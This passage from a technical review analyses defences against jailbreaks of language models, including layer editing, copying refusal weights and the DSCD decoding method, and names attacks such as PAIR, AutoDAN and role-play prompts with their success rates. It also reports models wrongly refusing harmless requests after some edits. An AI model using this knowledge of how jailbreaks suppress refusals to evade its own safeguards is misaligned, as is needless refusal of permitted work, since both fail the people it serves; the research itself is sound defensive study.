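The purpose of finding these layers was a defence called layer-specific editing (LED). After choosing the layers to edit, the method locates toxic layers, which it defines differently from DINM. Zhao and colleagues apply early exit at each layer during a successful jailbreak and compare the unsafe word that the model produced with the layer's most probable word:

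$$\text{toxic score} = \frac{q_j(\text{unsafe word})}{\max_x q_j(x)}.$$

A layer counts as toxic if its average score is above 0.5. Layers 29 to 31 qualified in both Llama-2 and Mistral-7B. This definition suits layer contrast better than a distance between hidden states, because it measures what the layer would predict. But the threshold is low enough that a layer can count as toxic even when it assigns more probability to refusing than to complying. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a layer gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, for a score of 0.67.

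LED trains the safety layers and a few middle layers until early exit at each toxic layer gives a safe response. It does not edit the toxic layers themselves, because Zhao and colleagues consider it impractical to remove all harmful knowledge from them. The training used 200 harmful requests with safe replies. Before the edit, Mistral-7B complied with 64.8% of plain harmful requests and with 85% to 100% of those using one of five jailbreak methods. Afterwards it complied with none of the plain requests and with 8% to 13% of the jailbreaks. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness marked out of 10, fell only from 7.26 to 7.08. In Llama-2, the most successful jailbreak method worked in 43.3% of cases before the edit, and no method worked in more than 1% afterwards.

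Zhao and colleagues also varied which layers of Mistral-7B they edited. The table gives the average success rate of four jailbreak methods.

| Layers edited | Jailbreaks that succeeded | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 21% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 25% | 7.13 |
| 26 | 87% | 7.04 |
| 2–9 | 9% | 6.64 |
| 2–6 and 13–15 | 11% | 7.08 |
| 2–6 and 26–28 | 24% | 6.78 |

They take these results as confirmation that the early layers are crucial. But editing layer 13, which is not one of their safety layers, worked nearly as well as editing layer 4. The experiment mainly shows that late edits are ineffective. Layer 26 is just below the toxic layers, so few layers remain to amplify a change made there, whereas a change at layer 4 or 13 passes through many more. The layers that are easiest to edit for safety need not be the ones that recognise harm. Editing only early layers also reduced helpfulness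 the most, because the model became too sensitive to harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

### Copying refusals into a base model

In *Localizing Safety Alignment* (August 2026), Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari tested which weights can add refusals to a model that lacks them. They used two pairs of models. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had received safety training. The researchers copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the base model and checked its answers by hand. They took up to 30 harmful prompts from each of three benchmarks, keeping only those that the safety-trained model refused and the base model answered. The unmodified base model would therefore score 0, and a complete copy of the safety-trained model would score 90.

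| Weights copied | Refusals, Qwen-based pair (28 layers) | Refusals, Llama-3.1-8B pair (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 17 | 5 |
| Feed-forward, all layers | 63 | 42 |
| Attention and feed-forward, lower half | 29 | 30 |
| Attention and feed-forward, upper half | 38 | 2 |
| Feed-forward, layers 8–11 only | 20 | 3 |

The feed-forward blocks, which Zong and colleagues call MLP layers, transferred far more refusals than the attention blocks did. Part of the difference may come from size, since the feed-forward blocks of Llama-3.1-8B contain about four times as many weights as its attention blocks. Separating the effect of size from the effect of block type would require comparing equal numbers of weights.

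To find the most important depth, Zong and colleagues divided the feed-forward weights into blocks of four layers. They added one block at a time, always choosing the block that increased refusals most. Layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches, one for each combination of model pair and benchmark. This range lies inside the safety layers that Li and colleagues found in Llama-2 and Llama-3, although the two groups used quite different methods.

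Layers 8 to 11 ranked first in all six searches, which is encouraging, but in two of them they tied with other blocks on refusals, and a secondary count of other safe answers decided the order. In one of these ties, no block produced any refusals on its own. Zong and colleagues later repeated the test for the Qwen-based pair with 100 new harmful prompts. Layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals, slightly more than the 11 from layers 20 to 23, while all the feed-forward blocks together produced 61.

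The blocks also worked better in combination than their separate results would suggest. On the 100 prompts, refusals rose from 13 with one block to 29 with two, 42 with three and 64 with six, then fell to 61 with all seven. Copying every feed-forward block also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts, again chosen for disagreement between the two original models, while layers 8 to 11 alone caused only one such refusal. Refusal seems to depend on several layers together, so a method that selects a single safety layer may capture only a small part of it.

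The upper layers of the Llama models appear to contribute little to refusing. Li and colleagues report a result for Llama-3-8B similar to the two refusals in the table. They copied the upper half of the instruction-tuned version into the base version, which then gave more logical answers but still did not refuse harmful requests. In the Qwen-based pair, however, the upper half transferred more refusals than the lower half.

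### Safety signals during a jailbreak

A jailbreak could succeed because the model fails to recognise the request as harmful, or because recognition no longer leads to a refusal. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by training a classifier for each layer to predict the type of request from the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. They used weak classifiers, such as a linear one, so that success would mean the model had already separated the types. They tested models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

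The classifiers could not distinguish harmful from harmless requests at the embedding, but after a few layers they were right more than 95% of the time. This also held for base models without safety training, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found no gap in such models. Both results can be correct, because cosine similarity reflects the whole hidden state, while a classifier can rely on a small part of it. The hidden states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but a classifier that uses only the second number can separate them. Safety training may therefore enlarge a distinction that the base model already makes.

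Zhou and colleagues then trained classifiers to distinguish jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and harmless requests. By layer 5, the linear classifier was at least 97% accurate in all ten models. They conclude that the early layers still represent jailbreaks as harmful. But jailbreak prompts often have an unusual form, and the classifier could have identified them by form alone. The harmless requests came from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, while the harmful ones came from existing benchmarks, so differences in style could also have helped the classifier separate those two groups. A stricter test would train the classifier only on harmless and plain harmful requests, then check whether it labels jailbreaks as harmful.

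Zhao and colleagues compared more closely matched prompts. They gradually changed each of 50 jailbreak prompts until the model refused, to get a plain harmful version. The hidden states for the two versions stayed similar through the middle layers and diverged only in the late ones. The researchers also found that some layers still gave refusal words a fairly high probability during a successful jailbreak. Both findings suggest that a jailbreak changes the final response without erasing every sign of harm from the model's internal layers.

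Zhou and colleagues used early exit to study how recognizing a harmful request might lead to a refusal. In Llama2-7b-chat, they found that the first layers predicted meaningless tokens. At layers 16 to 24, positive words appeared for harmless requests and negative words for harmful ones. The last layers turned these into the opening of an answer or a refusal. The base model predicted the same kind of formatting word, such as "answer", for both types of request. Under a jailbreak, the tone of the words in the middle layers of safety-trained models became ambiguous.

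Zhou and colleagues measured how consistently a layer's five most probable words recurred across harmful requests. A score of 1 means the same five words appeared every time. Llama2-7b-chat averaged 0.66 over its middle layers and complied with 5% of jailbreaks, while Vicuna-7B averaged 0.25 and complied with 65%. Across seven models, the correlation between consistency and successful jailbreaks was −0.81. Three of the seven are Llama models from Meta with high consistency and very few successful jailbreaks, so the correlation may partly reflect how Meta trains its models.

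### Recognition as a decoding constraint

A layer-contrastive method uses an inner layer only through its early-exit prediction, so recognising harm at that layer helps only if it makes refusal words more probable there. For example, a simplified rule might multiply each word's final-layer probability by its safety-layer probability and then rescale the results. If the final layer gives "Sure" 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.4, and the safety layer gives them 0.02 and 0.08, the probability of "Sorry" rises to 0.73. If the safety layer instead gives both words 0.00001, "Sorry" stays at 0.4, even if a classifier could detect harmful requests from that layer's hidden state with 99% accuracy.

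In Llama2-7b-chat, classifiers separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly by layer 5, but words that express disapproval appear only around layers 16 to 24. Those later layers are above the safety layers that Li and colleagues identified, and far above the shallow layers that DSCD mostly selects in this model. If the aim is to reinforce a prediction that favours refusing, DSCD's rule seems to select layers that are too shallow.

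Layers 16 to 24 might not be good choices either. A negative word that could not begin a reply would fail the plausibility cut-off and have no effect. These layers' predictions also become ambiguous during a jailbreak, when the constraint matters most. The refusal words that Zhao and colleagues saw surviving in some layers are more promising. For successful jailbreaks, one could compare the probabilities each layer gives to the opening of a refusal and the opening of a compliant answer. A layer that consistently gave the refusal opening a higher probability could reasonably be called a "safety layer" in DSCD's sense.

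Another problem is that DSCD selects a safety layer for every word of the reply, while Li et al. and Zhou et al. examined the hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the reply begins. Once the model has started a harmful answer, the same layers may mostly predict how that answer continues. Neither study tested whether those layers would still favour a safer word.

The ability to recognise harm may be more useful for deciding when to intervene than for choosing the next word. A classifier could read the hidden state of a middle layer and activate a separate constraint only when it detects a harmful request. This would leave most harmless answers unchanged, but the classifier would still have to tell harmful requests from those that only sound harmful. The safety layers do this imperfectly. When Li and colleagues amplified layers 6 to 14 in Llama2-7b-chat, its refusals of harmless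 requests with dangerous-sounding verbs rose from 23% to 41%.

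## Combining the three layers to reduce toxic output

DSCD does not first check whether a request is harmful. It applies its constraint at every token of every reply. Dong and colleagues take the early-exit distributions of the hallucination layer $H$, the safety layer $S$ and the toxic layer $T$, and combine them into one:

$$q_B(x) = q_H(x) - q_S(x) + q_T(x).$$

They call $q_B$ the distribution of the "toxic regions", and it replaces the single contrast layer in DoLa's score. A token that passes the plausibility cut-off, with α again at 0.1, gets the score

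$$F(x) = \log \frac{q_N(x)}{q_B(x)},$$

where $q_N$ is the final layer's distribution (the paper writes $q_E$). Because $q_B$ is in the denominator, words that the hallucination or toxic layer favours become less likely, and words that the safety layer favours become more likely.

Suppose a model is about to answer a harmful request and can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry".

| | "Sure" | "Sorry" |
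|---|---|---|
| Final layer, $q_N$ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Hallucination layer, $q_H$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Safety layer, $q_S$ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Toxic layer, $q_T$ | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Combined, $q_B$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ratio, $q_N/q_B$ | 0.67 | 4 |
| Output probability | 0.14 | 0.86 |

Ordinary greedy decoding would begin with "Sure", while DSCD begins with "Sorry". With only the toxic layer in the denominator, "Sorry" would reach 0.61, so the other two layers strengthen the correction in this example.

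### Negative values

The values of $q_B$ always add up to 1, since they come from adding two distributions and subtracting a third. But single values can be negative. If the three layers give a token probabilities of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.10, then

$$q_B = 0.05 - 0.20 + 0.10 = -0.05,$$

and the logarithm of a negative ratio is undefined. This happens whenever the safety layer gives a token more probability than the other two layers combined.

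Those are the tokens that the method most needs to promote. Suppose "Sorry" has a final probability of 0.30, with the hallucination and toxic layers as above. If the safety layer gives it 0.10, the ratio is 6. At 0.14 the ratio is 30, at 0.15 the formula divides by zero, and above that the score is undefined. The safety layer can therefore help only within a narrow range, where it gives a plausible word noticeable probability but less than the other two layers' combined probability.

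A program needs a rule for these cases because numerical libraries return "not a number" for the logarithm of a negative value, and the softmax then gives every token that result. The choice of rule matters a great deal. The next table extends the example to three tokens. "Sure" has a probability of 0.60 at the final layer and 0.35, 0.30 and 0.70 at the inner layers $H$, $S$ and $T$. "The" has 0.10 at the final layer and 0.60, 0.50 and 0.20 at the same inner layers.

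| Rule for the negative value | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with a tiny positive number | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Exclude the token | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Combine logarithms instead of probabilities | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.03 |

The last rule replaces $q_B$ with $q_H\,q_T/q_S$, which is always positive. It is a different method from the published formula, though a reasonable one.

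Dong and colleagues state no rule in the paper. They name a code repository, but in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* that accompanies the paper (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), they write that they will release the code with documentation in the future. The code almost certainly does something that the formula leaves out, judging by their ablation, which tests the layers separately and in combination. One variant uses $q_H - q_S$, whose values add up to 0, so some must be negative unless the two distributions are identical. Another reverses all the signs, and its values add up to −1. Negative values do no harm at tokens that fail the cut-off, but they are very unlikely to have missed every plausible token in hundreds of replies, and both variants still produced ordinary-looking results. Dong and colleagues describe the first variant as subtracting one layer's "logits distribution" from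 another's, so they may have combined logits, which has the same effect as combining logarithms.

### When the layers cancel

If the same layer is both the hallucination layer and the safety layer, its prediction cancels:

$$q_B = q_H - q_H + q_T = q_T.$$

The three-layer method then subtracts only the toxic layer, and combining logarithms gives the same result. Dong and colleagues don't report how often the method reduces to this subtraction. In Llama2-7b-chat and Mistral-7b-v0.1, it is most likely to do so at tokens where the hallucination rule does not pick the embedding.

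Under the published formula, $H$ and $S$ can nearly cancel even when they come from different layers. If both distributions are nearly flat, each gives a plausible word a probability of about 0.00003 in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Adding one such value to a toxic-layer probability of 0.1 and subtracting the other changes almost nothing. Combining logarithms would keep more of the difference between $H$ and $S$, because the difference between two logarithms depends on the ratio of the probabilities and not on their size.

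Cancellation is a particular problem if the toxic layer resembles the final layer, as it might in Mistral, where the toxic layer is layer 31 of 32. Suppose the final layer gives three tokens probabilities of (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) and the toxic layer gives (0.55, 0.38, 0.07). Dividing the first set by the second and normalizing gives output probabilities of about (0.27, 0.31, 0.42). The least likely token becomes the most likely because the final layer raised its probability from 0.07 to 0.10. The output then depends on how the final layer adjusts the model's prediction, which may have nothing to do with safety.

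In Qwen2-7b-instruct, all three layers are deep in the network, and the hallucination layer is sometimes the same as the toxic layer. This doubles the toxic layer's weight, giving $q_B = 2q_T - q_S$. The formula then fails whenever the safety layer gives a word more than twice the toxic layer's probability. The safety and toxic layers cannot coincide unless all the candidate layers make the same prediction, because the safety rule selects the layer that diverges most from the toxic layer.

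### Separating the layers on SafeEdit

Most of the evidence for DSCD comes from the SafeEdit benchmark. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with DINM. GPT-4 wrote harmful questions in nine categories, including offensiveness, bias, illegal activities and privacy. The researchers inserted these questions into attack prompts, many of which ask the model to play a role. The test set combines 90 questions with 15 attack prompts to make 1,350 adversarial requests. A trained classifier labels each reply as safe or unsafe, so the score doesn't separate toxic wording from compliance with harmful requests.

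SafeEdit reports five defence success rates. The first is for the adversarial request. The other four are for the question without an attack prompt, the same question with another attack, another question with the same attack, and another question with another attack. Wang and colleagues designed these four to check whether an edit made for one request protects against others. DSCD doesn't edit anything, so its five rates just measure defence on five sets of harmful requests.

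Dong and colleagues average the five rates. Their ablation on Llama2-7b-chat doesn't state how many requests they used, but the percentages reveal it approximately. For example, the row for the toxic layer includes 52.86%, which is 37 out of 70 and cannot come from fewer than 70 replies. If $p_i$ are the five rates and $n$ is the number of replies behind each, the standard error of their average is

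$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{5}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n}}.$$

The table applies this formula to each row.

| Layers in the denominator | Average defence success (%) | Implied replies per rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary decoding) | 57.52 | 210 | 1.4 |
| $H$ | 60.00 | 98 | 2.1 |
| $T$ | 61.71 | 70 | 2.4 |
| $H + T$ | 60.82 | 98 | 2.1 |
| $H - S$ | 61.63 | 49 or 98 | 3.0 or 2.1 |
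| $H - S + T$ | 65.93 | 135 | 1.8 |
| $H - S + T$, toxic layer fixed in advance | 62.12 | 1,350 | 0.6 |
| $S - H - T$ (signs reversed) | 56.48 | 210 | 1.4 |

As a rough guide, a difference is unlikely to be chance if it exceeds twice its own standard error.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | Standard error of the difference | More than twice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three layers against none | 8.4 | 2.3 | Yes |
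| All three, toxic layer fixed, against none | 4.6 | 1.5 | Yes |
| All three against signs reversed | 9.5 | 2.3 | Yes |
| All three against $H$ | 5.9 | 2.8 | Barely |
| All three against $H + T$ | 5.1 | 2.8 | No |
| All three against $H - S$ | 4.3 | 2.8 to 3.5 | No |
| All three against $T$ | 4.2 | 3.0 | No |
| $T$ against none | 4.2 | 2.8 | No |
| $H - S$ against none | 4.1 | 2.6 to 3.3 | No |
| $H$ against none | 2.5 | 2.6 | No |
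| Signs reversed against none | −1.0 | 2.0 | No |

The complete method improved on ordinary decoding, but the ablation can't show which layers were responsible. Dong and colleagues interpret the gains from using $T$ or $H$ alone as evidence that these layers contain toxic content, but both gains could be due to chance. It is also unclear from the data whether adding $H$ and $S$ improves on the toxic layer alone, so the layers' effects could often cancel each other out.

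Because $H - S$ scored higher than $H + T$, Dong and colleagues also argue that choosing layers token by token works better than choosing one for the whole sequence. The difference in scores is 0.8 points, or 4 replies out of 490.

These error estimates are probably too small. The 1,350 test requests combine 90 questions with 15 attack prompts, so the replies are not independent. Dong and colleagues also state in the checklist that their results are averages over several runs, so the 210 replies might be three answers to each of 70 requests. If the true standard errors were twice as large, even the 8.4-point gain would fall short of the threshold. Testing both methods on identical requests would make the comparison more precise, but the different sample sizes suggest that Dong and colleagues did not do this for every row.

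The reversed version is the most informative control, because it should make the model less safe if the three layers carry the information their names suggest. On average it made almost no difference. For the original adversarial requests, it scored higher than the correct version, at 60.95% against 59.26%, while ordinary decoding scored 51.90%. The reversal clearly did harm only when both the question and the attack differed, with a success rate of 31.43% compared with 46.67% for ordinary decoding. Part of DSCD's gain on the first measure may come from disturbing the model's output in either direction, since an attack prompt that depends on a particular continuation could fail after any disturbance.

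Reversing the signs did have the expected effect on toxic wording. Dong and colleagues used a prompt that led several models to complete a sentence with a swear word. DSCD lowered the word's average probability by 48.7%, and the reversed version raised it by 11.2%. But the test used only one prompt, and Mistral wrote the same harmless continuation under all three conditions.

### Other models and a second judge

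Dong and colleagues tested four models of about 7 billion parameters, including an "uncensored" Llama-2 and the base model Mistral-7b-v0.1. For the main results, they judged the outputs with a classifier based on RoBERTa, an older language model. They then repeated part of the evaluation with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives average defence success on SafeEdit in per cent, first for ordinary decoding and then for DSCD with the toxic layer located separately for each request.

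| Model | RoBERTa | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-chat | 57.5 → 65.9 | 42.9 → 45.7 |
| Llama2-7b-chat-uncensored | 36.0 → 50.9 | 42.9 → 62.4 |
| Qwen2-7b-instruct | 42.1 → 57.9 | 36.7 → 41.6 |
| Mistral-7b-v0.1 | 43.3 → 51.3 | – |

With RoBERTa, all four gains are more than three times their standard errors, assuming the replies are independent, so DSCD clearly changes something that this classifier detects. But Dong and colleagues themselves call RoBERTa's scoring inaccurate, writing that it only recognises certain tokens from its training data and doesn't understand the reply. Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of about 97% for the classifier they trained for SafeEdit. Its accuracy could well be lower on replies that a decoding method has altered, which may differ from those in its training data.

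The gains were much smaller with GPT-4o as the judge, in the two models with usable figures. Llama2-7b-chat gained 2.9 points, with a standard error of about 4.7, and Qwen2 gained 4.9 points, with a standard error of about 4.2. Dong and colleagues limited these tests because of GPT-4o's cost, and the percentages suggest that each rate is based on only 35 to 49 replies. So the results from the judge they trust more don't confirm an improvement from DSCD alone, but a sample this small could easily miss a real one.

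The GPT-4o figures for the uncensored Llama-2 are not reliable enough to use. The row for ordinary decoding has the same scores as the row for the ordinary Llama2-7b-chat, so the apparent 20-point gain may come from comparing two different models. Four other rows, which combine DSCD with further training of the uncensored model, contain the same 20 defence rates in the RoBERTa and GPT-4o tables. The two judges differ by about 15 to 20 points on Llama2-7b-chat and would not agree on all 20 rates by chance, so one set is probably a copy of the other. The paper also misstates the average for Qwen2 with a fixed toxic layer as 56.30%, when the five rates average 57.78%.

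Llama2-7b-chat and Qwen2 already refused most questions without an attack prompt, and DSCD may have made their answers to these questions less safe. The share of answers RoBERTa classified as safe fell from 90.5% to 88.1% for Llama2-7b-chat and from 76.3% to 69.6% for Qwen2. Under GPT-4o's classification, the share fell from 68.5% to 67.3% and from 67.3% to 63.3%, respectively. For Mistral and the uncensored Llama-2, which complied with about half of these questions, the share RoBERTa classified as safe rose by 9 and 18 points. Each decline could be chance, but the pattern is what one would expect if the toxic layer often predicts a refusal when the final layer does, so that subtracting its prediction weakens the refusal.

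In a separate test, Dong and colleagues gave Llama2-7b-chat a safe and an unsafe answer to each of the 1,350 requests and checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. The safe answer was more probable for 1,062 requests (78.7%) with ordinary decoding and 1,077 (79.8%) with DSCD. The candidate layers for this test were the even-numbered layers up to 16 and the final layer. They did not include layer 28, the usual toxic layer in this model, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of contrasting with that layer.

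### Gains and losses on other harmful requests

Dong and colleagues used three other collections of harmful requests: HarmfulQA, DangerousQA and AdvBench. The table shows the percentage of safe replies on HarmfulQA and DangerousQA, again for ordinary decoding and then for DSCD.

| Model | HarmfulQA, RoBERTa | HarmfulQA, GPT-4o | DangerousQA, RoBERTa | DangerousQA, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-chat | 69.6 → 70.4 | 96.0 → 98.0 | 94.1 → 98.0 | 39.6 → 34.7 |
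| Llama2-7b-chat-uncensored | 70.7 → 86.3 | 89.1 → 93.1 | 40.6 → 62.4 | 86.1 → 82.2 |
| Qwen2-7b-instruct | 66.7 → 59.3 | 96.0 → 97.0 | 86.1 → 85.1 | 67.3 → 73.3 |
| Mistral-7b-v0.1 | 72.6 → 85.9 | 90.1 → 91.1 | 62.4 → 45.5 | 65.3 → 69.3 |

On DangerousQA, the two judges, RoBERTa and GPT-4o, disagree about the direction of the change in all four models. They also disagree about the models' ordinary replies. RoBERTa rates 94% of Llama2-7b-chat's as safe, while GPT-4o rates 40% as safe. GPT-4o also rates the uncensored model's replies as safe more than twice as often as the safety-trained model's, which is implausible. These figures don't support a conclusion in either direction.

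DSCD's largest losses occur in Mistral. With RoBERTa as the judge, Mistral's safe share fell by 16.8 points on DangerousQA and from 64.7% to 51.2% on AdvBench, but rose by 13.3 points on HarmfulQA. All three changes are more than twice their standard errors, so the effect seems to depend on the requests, even within one model and with one judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, Mistral's safe share on AdvBench barely changed, from 71.3% to 70.3%.

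Dong and colleagues conclude that DSCD "consistently demonstrates generalizable detoxification effects" because the average change is positive on each collection. An average over four models can hide large losses in one of them. The paper also misreports the GPT-4o average for DangerousQA as 0.99 points, which is the sum of the four changes. The correct average is 0.25.

### Comparison with DINM

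DINM, the editing method that is the source of DSCD's rule for finding the toxic layer, scores far higher. The comparison is not quite even, because DINM trains on a safe answer to the request before the test. It also adds a sentence to the end of every request, asking for a correct answer if the request is reasonable. Wang and colleagues tested this sentence without any editing, and tested the edit on a randomly chosen layer. The table gives the average of the five SafeEdit defence success rates.

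| Method | Source of the result | Llama2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b-v0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Wang and colleagues | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Added sentence only | Wang and colleagues | 64.8 | 71.6 |
| DINM on a random layer | Wang and colleagues | 80.3 | 67.9 |
| DINM | Wang and colleagues | 88.6 | 96.6 |
| No defence | Dong and colleagues | 57.5 | 43.3 |
| DSCD | Dong and colleagues | 65.9 | 51.3 |
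| DINM | Dong and colleagues | 95.2 | 74.8 |
| DINM with DSCD | Dong and colleagues | 98.8 | 78.5 |

The added sentence alone raised defence success by 21 points in Llama2-7b-chat and by 26 points in Mistral. DSCD raised it by about 8 points in each. The two groups measured these gains separately, so the comparison is approximate. Still, a defence that reads the inner layers at every token should at least be compared with one extra sentence in the prompt, and Dong and colleagues did not test that sentence on its own.

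In Mistral, editing a random layer worked slightly worse than the sentence alone, but editing the layer with the greatest distance raised the score to 96.6%. This is good evidence that the distance rule finds a useful layer to edit, but not that the layer's early-exit prediction favours toxic words.

Adding DSCD to DINM raised the share of replies that RoBERTa classified as safe by 3.6 percentage points in each model. In Llama2-7b-chat, the increase from 95.2% to 98.8% is well outside the sampling error. With GPT-4o as the judge, the same two methods scored 61.3% and 63.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4o classified more than a third of the combined method's replies as unsafe, while RoBERTa classified nearly all of them as safe. In Qwen2, the GPT-4o score rose from 74.3% to 79.4%, again with too few replies to rule out chance.

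The differences between the two papers' results are larger than the improvement from DSCD. Without any defence, Llama2-7b-chat scored 14 points higher in Dong and colleagues' tests than in the original ones. On Mistral, DINM scored 22 points lower than in the original tests, and adding DSCD still left it 18 points below the original result for DINM alone. The sample of requests, the decoding settings or the implementation of the edit might explain these differences. Until someone identifies the cause, the claim that the combination is the best available method applies only to Dong and colleagues' set-up.

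### Comparison with further training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on safe answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to prefer the safe answer in each pair. Dong and colleagues tested each method alone and with DSCD. The scores are again SafeEdit averages in per cent.

| Method | Llama2-7b-chat-uncensored, RoBERTa | Qwen2-7b-instruct, RoBERTa | Qwen2-7b-instruct, GPT-4o |
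|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 36.0 | 42.1 | 36.7 |
| DSCD | 50.9 | 57.9 | 41.6 |
| SFT | 71.8 | 56.4 | 62.4 |
| SFT with DSCD | 75.0 | 72.8 | 70.8 |
| DPO | 56.4 | 50.8 | 48.8 |
| DPO with DSCD | 61.2 | 54.0 | 55.6 |

The ranking for Qwen2 depends on the judge. DSCD is slightly ahead of SFT and 7 points ahead of DPO when RoBERTa scores the outputs, but 21 points behind SFT and 7 behind DPO when GPT-4o does. On the uncensored Llama-2, SFT did far better than DSCD even when RoBERTa scored the outputs.

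DSCD looks more useful as an addition to a trained model. It increased every SFT and DPO score in the table, and for SFT in Qwen2 both judges' scores rose considerably, by 16 and 8 points. This may be because training raises the probability of refusing more in the final layer than in the inner layers. Dividing the final layer's predictions by those of the inner layers would then amplify what the training had added. Dong and colleagues don't compare the layers before and after training, so this is a guess.

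Further training can make a model less accurate on other tasks, which DSCD might avoid. When Wang and colleagues trained Mistral to refuse harmful requests, its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 51.2% to 10.2% with SFT and to 6.1% with DPO. DINM reduced it only to 42.9%. This Mistral model had no earlier chat training, which may have made the drop larger. Llama2-7b-chat lost less than one percentage point with SFT and five with DPO.

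### SafeDecoding and external experts

SafeDecoding also changes the next-token probabilities, but it obtains its safe prediction from a second, specially trained model. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, collected 36 harmful questions and let the original model answer them. GPT-4 selected the answers that were effective refusals, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on them. This copy is the expert. At each step the method scores a token by

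$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\bigl(p_{\text{expert}}(x) - p(x)\bigr),$$

where $p$ is the original model's probability and α sets the strength of the correction. The method then rescales the scores to add up to 1. It applies the correction only to the first few tokens, because a reply that opens with a refusal usually continues as one.

Training gives the difference in brackets a clear meaning. The expert should give refusal words more probability than the original model does when a request is harmful, but when the request is harmless the two models should mostly agree, so the correction should be small. In DSCD, nothing in training has made the difference between the three layers correspond to safety.

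DSCD and SafeDecoding also differ in which words they can promote. Xu and colleagues found that during a successful jailbreak, refusal words remain among the most probable tokens but are much less probable than the compliant opening. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.90 and "Sorry" 0.05. DSCD's cut-off is 0.09, so it excludes "Sorry" before the inner layers can have any effect. SafeDecoding instead considers tokens that rank highly in both the original and expert models, whatever their probabilities. If the expert gives "Sure" 0.10 and "Sorry" 0.80, and α is 0.8, the scores become 0.26 and 0.65, and the reply begins with "Sorry". DSCD can tip the model towards refusing when the two openings have similar probabilities, but it can't overcome a large gap. It could still intervene later in the reply, which SafeDecoding does not.

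Dong and colleagues compared DSCD with SafeDecoding on Llama2-7b-chat, fixing DSCD's toxic layer in advance. In one attack, PAIR, a second language model rewrites a harmful request until the target model stops refusing it. PAIR succeeded 18% of the time without a defence, 10% with DSCD and 4% with SafeDecoding. These rates suggest 50 requests, which would mean 9, 5 and 2 successful attacks. The difference between DSCD and no defence could be due to chance, and so could the difference between DSCD and SafeDecoding. AutoDAN, which evolves its prompts with a genetic algorithm, succeeded 2% of the time without a defence and never with either method. Xu and colleagues also tested SafeDecoding against other attacks, including DeepInception and GCG, which optimises a string of added characters, but Dong and colleagues did not test DSCD against these two.

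The order is reversed on SafeEdit. SafeDecoding averaged 59.6% in the RoBERTa evaluation, barely above the undefended model's 57.5%, and DSCD with a fixed toxic layer averaged 62.1%. Adding DSCD to SafeDecoding gave 62.0%. These differences are small compared with their sampling errors. In the table comparing the two methods directly, the attack success rate on SafeEdit is 0% even without a defence, although RoBERTa classified about 42% of the undefended model's replies as unsafe. The two measures evidently define a successful attack differently, so neither method's advantage in one table can be assumed to hold in the other.

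DSCD differs less from existing decoding methods for detoxification than Dong and colleagues suggest when they say that all of those methods rely on external constraints. *Large Language Models can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had already described one that uses the model's own internal representations, with no external reward model and no retraining. Both methods need labelled examples. The earlier method uses them to learn to separate toxic from non-toxic text, and DSCD uses a safe and an unsafe answer to locate the toxic layer.

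External experts also need less compute than they used to. *SecDecoding* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses two small models, one of them fine-tuned for safety, and steers a larger model by the difference between their predictions. Wang, Liu and colleagues report attack success rates near zero on several large models. The auxiliary model has 1 billion parameters and can also draft tokens for the large model to check (speculative decoding), which makes generation up to 1.5 times as fast. So although DSCD needs no second model, it does not necessarily decode faster.

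## Fixing the layers in advance or choosing them for each token

DSCD chooses some of its layers again at each token but keeps the toxic layer fixed, either for one reply or for all replies. Choosing layers at each token lets the constraint adapt to the word the model is about to write, but it takes more computation and helps only if the selection rule finds better layers than a sensible fixed choice would. Most of the evidence on this comes from DoLa and its successors, which target false statements rather than toxic ones.

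### Three options

Let $A$ be a method's accuracy on a set of validation questions. A designer can choose the contrast layer $M$ in one of these ways:

- **One fixed layer.** Test every inner layer on the validation questions and use the best one for all tokens: $M = \arg\max_j A(j)$.
- **A choice within a range.** Use the validation questions to choose a range of layers $B$, then pick a layer from it at each token $t$: $M_t = \arg\max_{j \in B} \mathrm{JSD}(q_N, q_j)$.
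- **A choice among all layers.** Apply the same rule at each token without limiting the range.

In DoLa, Chuang and colleagues choose a layer for each token from a range of candidates, and they call the fixed-layer version DoLa-static. They argue that the layer with the plausible but less factual guess changes from token to token, since predictions for names and dates settle in later layers than predictions for ordinary words. Using a range also reduces tuning. They divide LLaMA-7B into two ranges and LLaMA-65B into four, so validation takes two to four runs, compared with 16 to 40 for testing layers one at a time.

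They also worry that a fixed layer suits only the data used to find it. On a random tenth of the GSM8K training questions, layer 10 worked best in LLaMA-7B. On another tenth, layer 2 did, and using layer 10 there lowered the score. But each sample has only about 750 questions, and the model solves roughly 11% of them. The standard error of such a score is

$$\sqrt{0.11 \times 0.89 / 750} \approx 1.1 \text{ percentage points},$$

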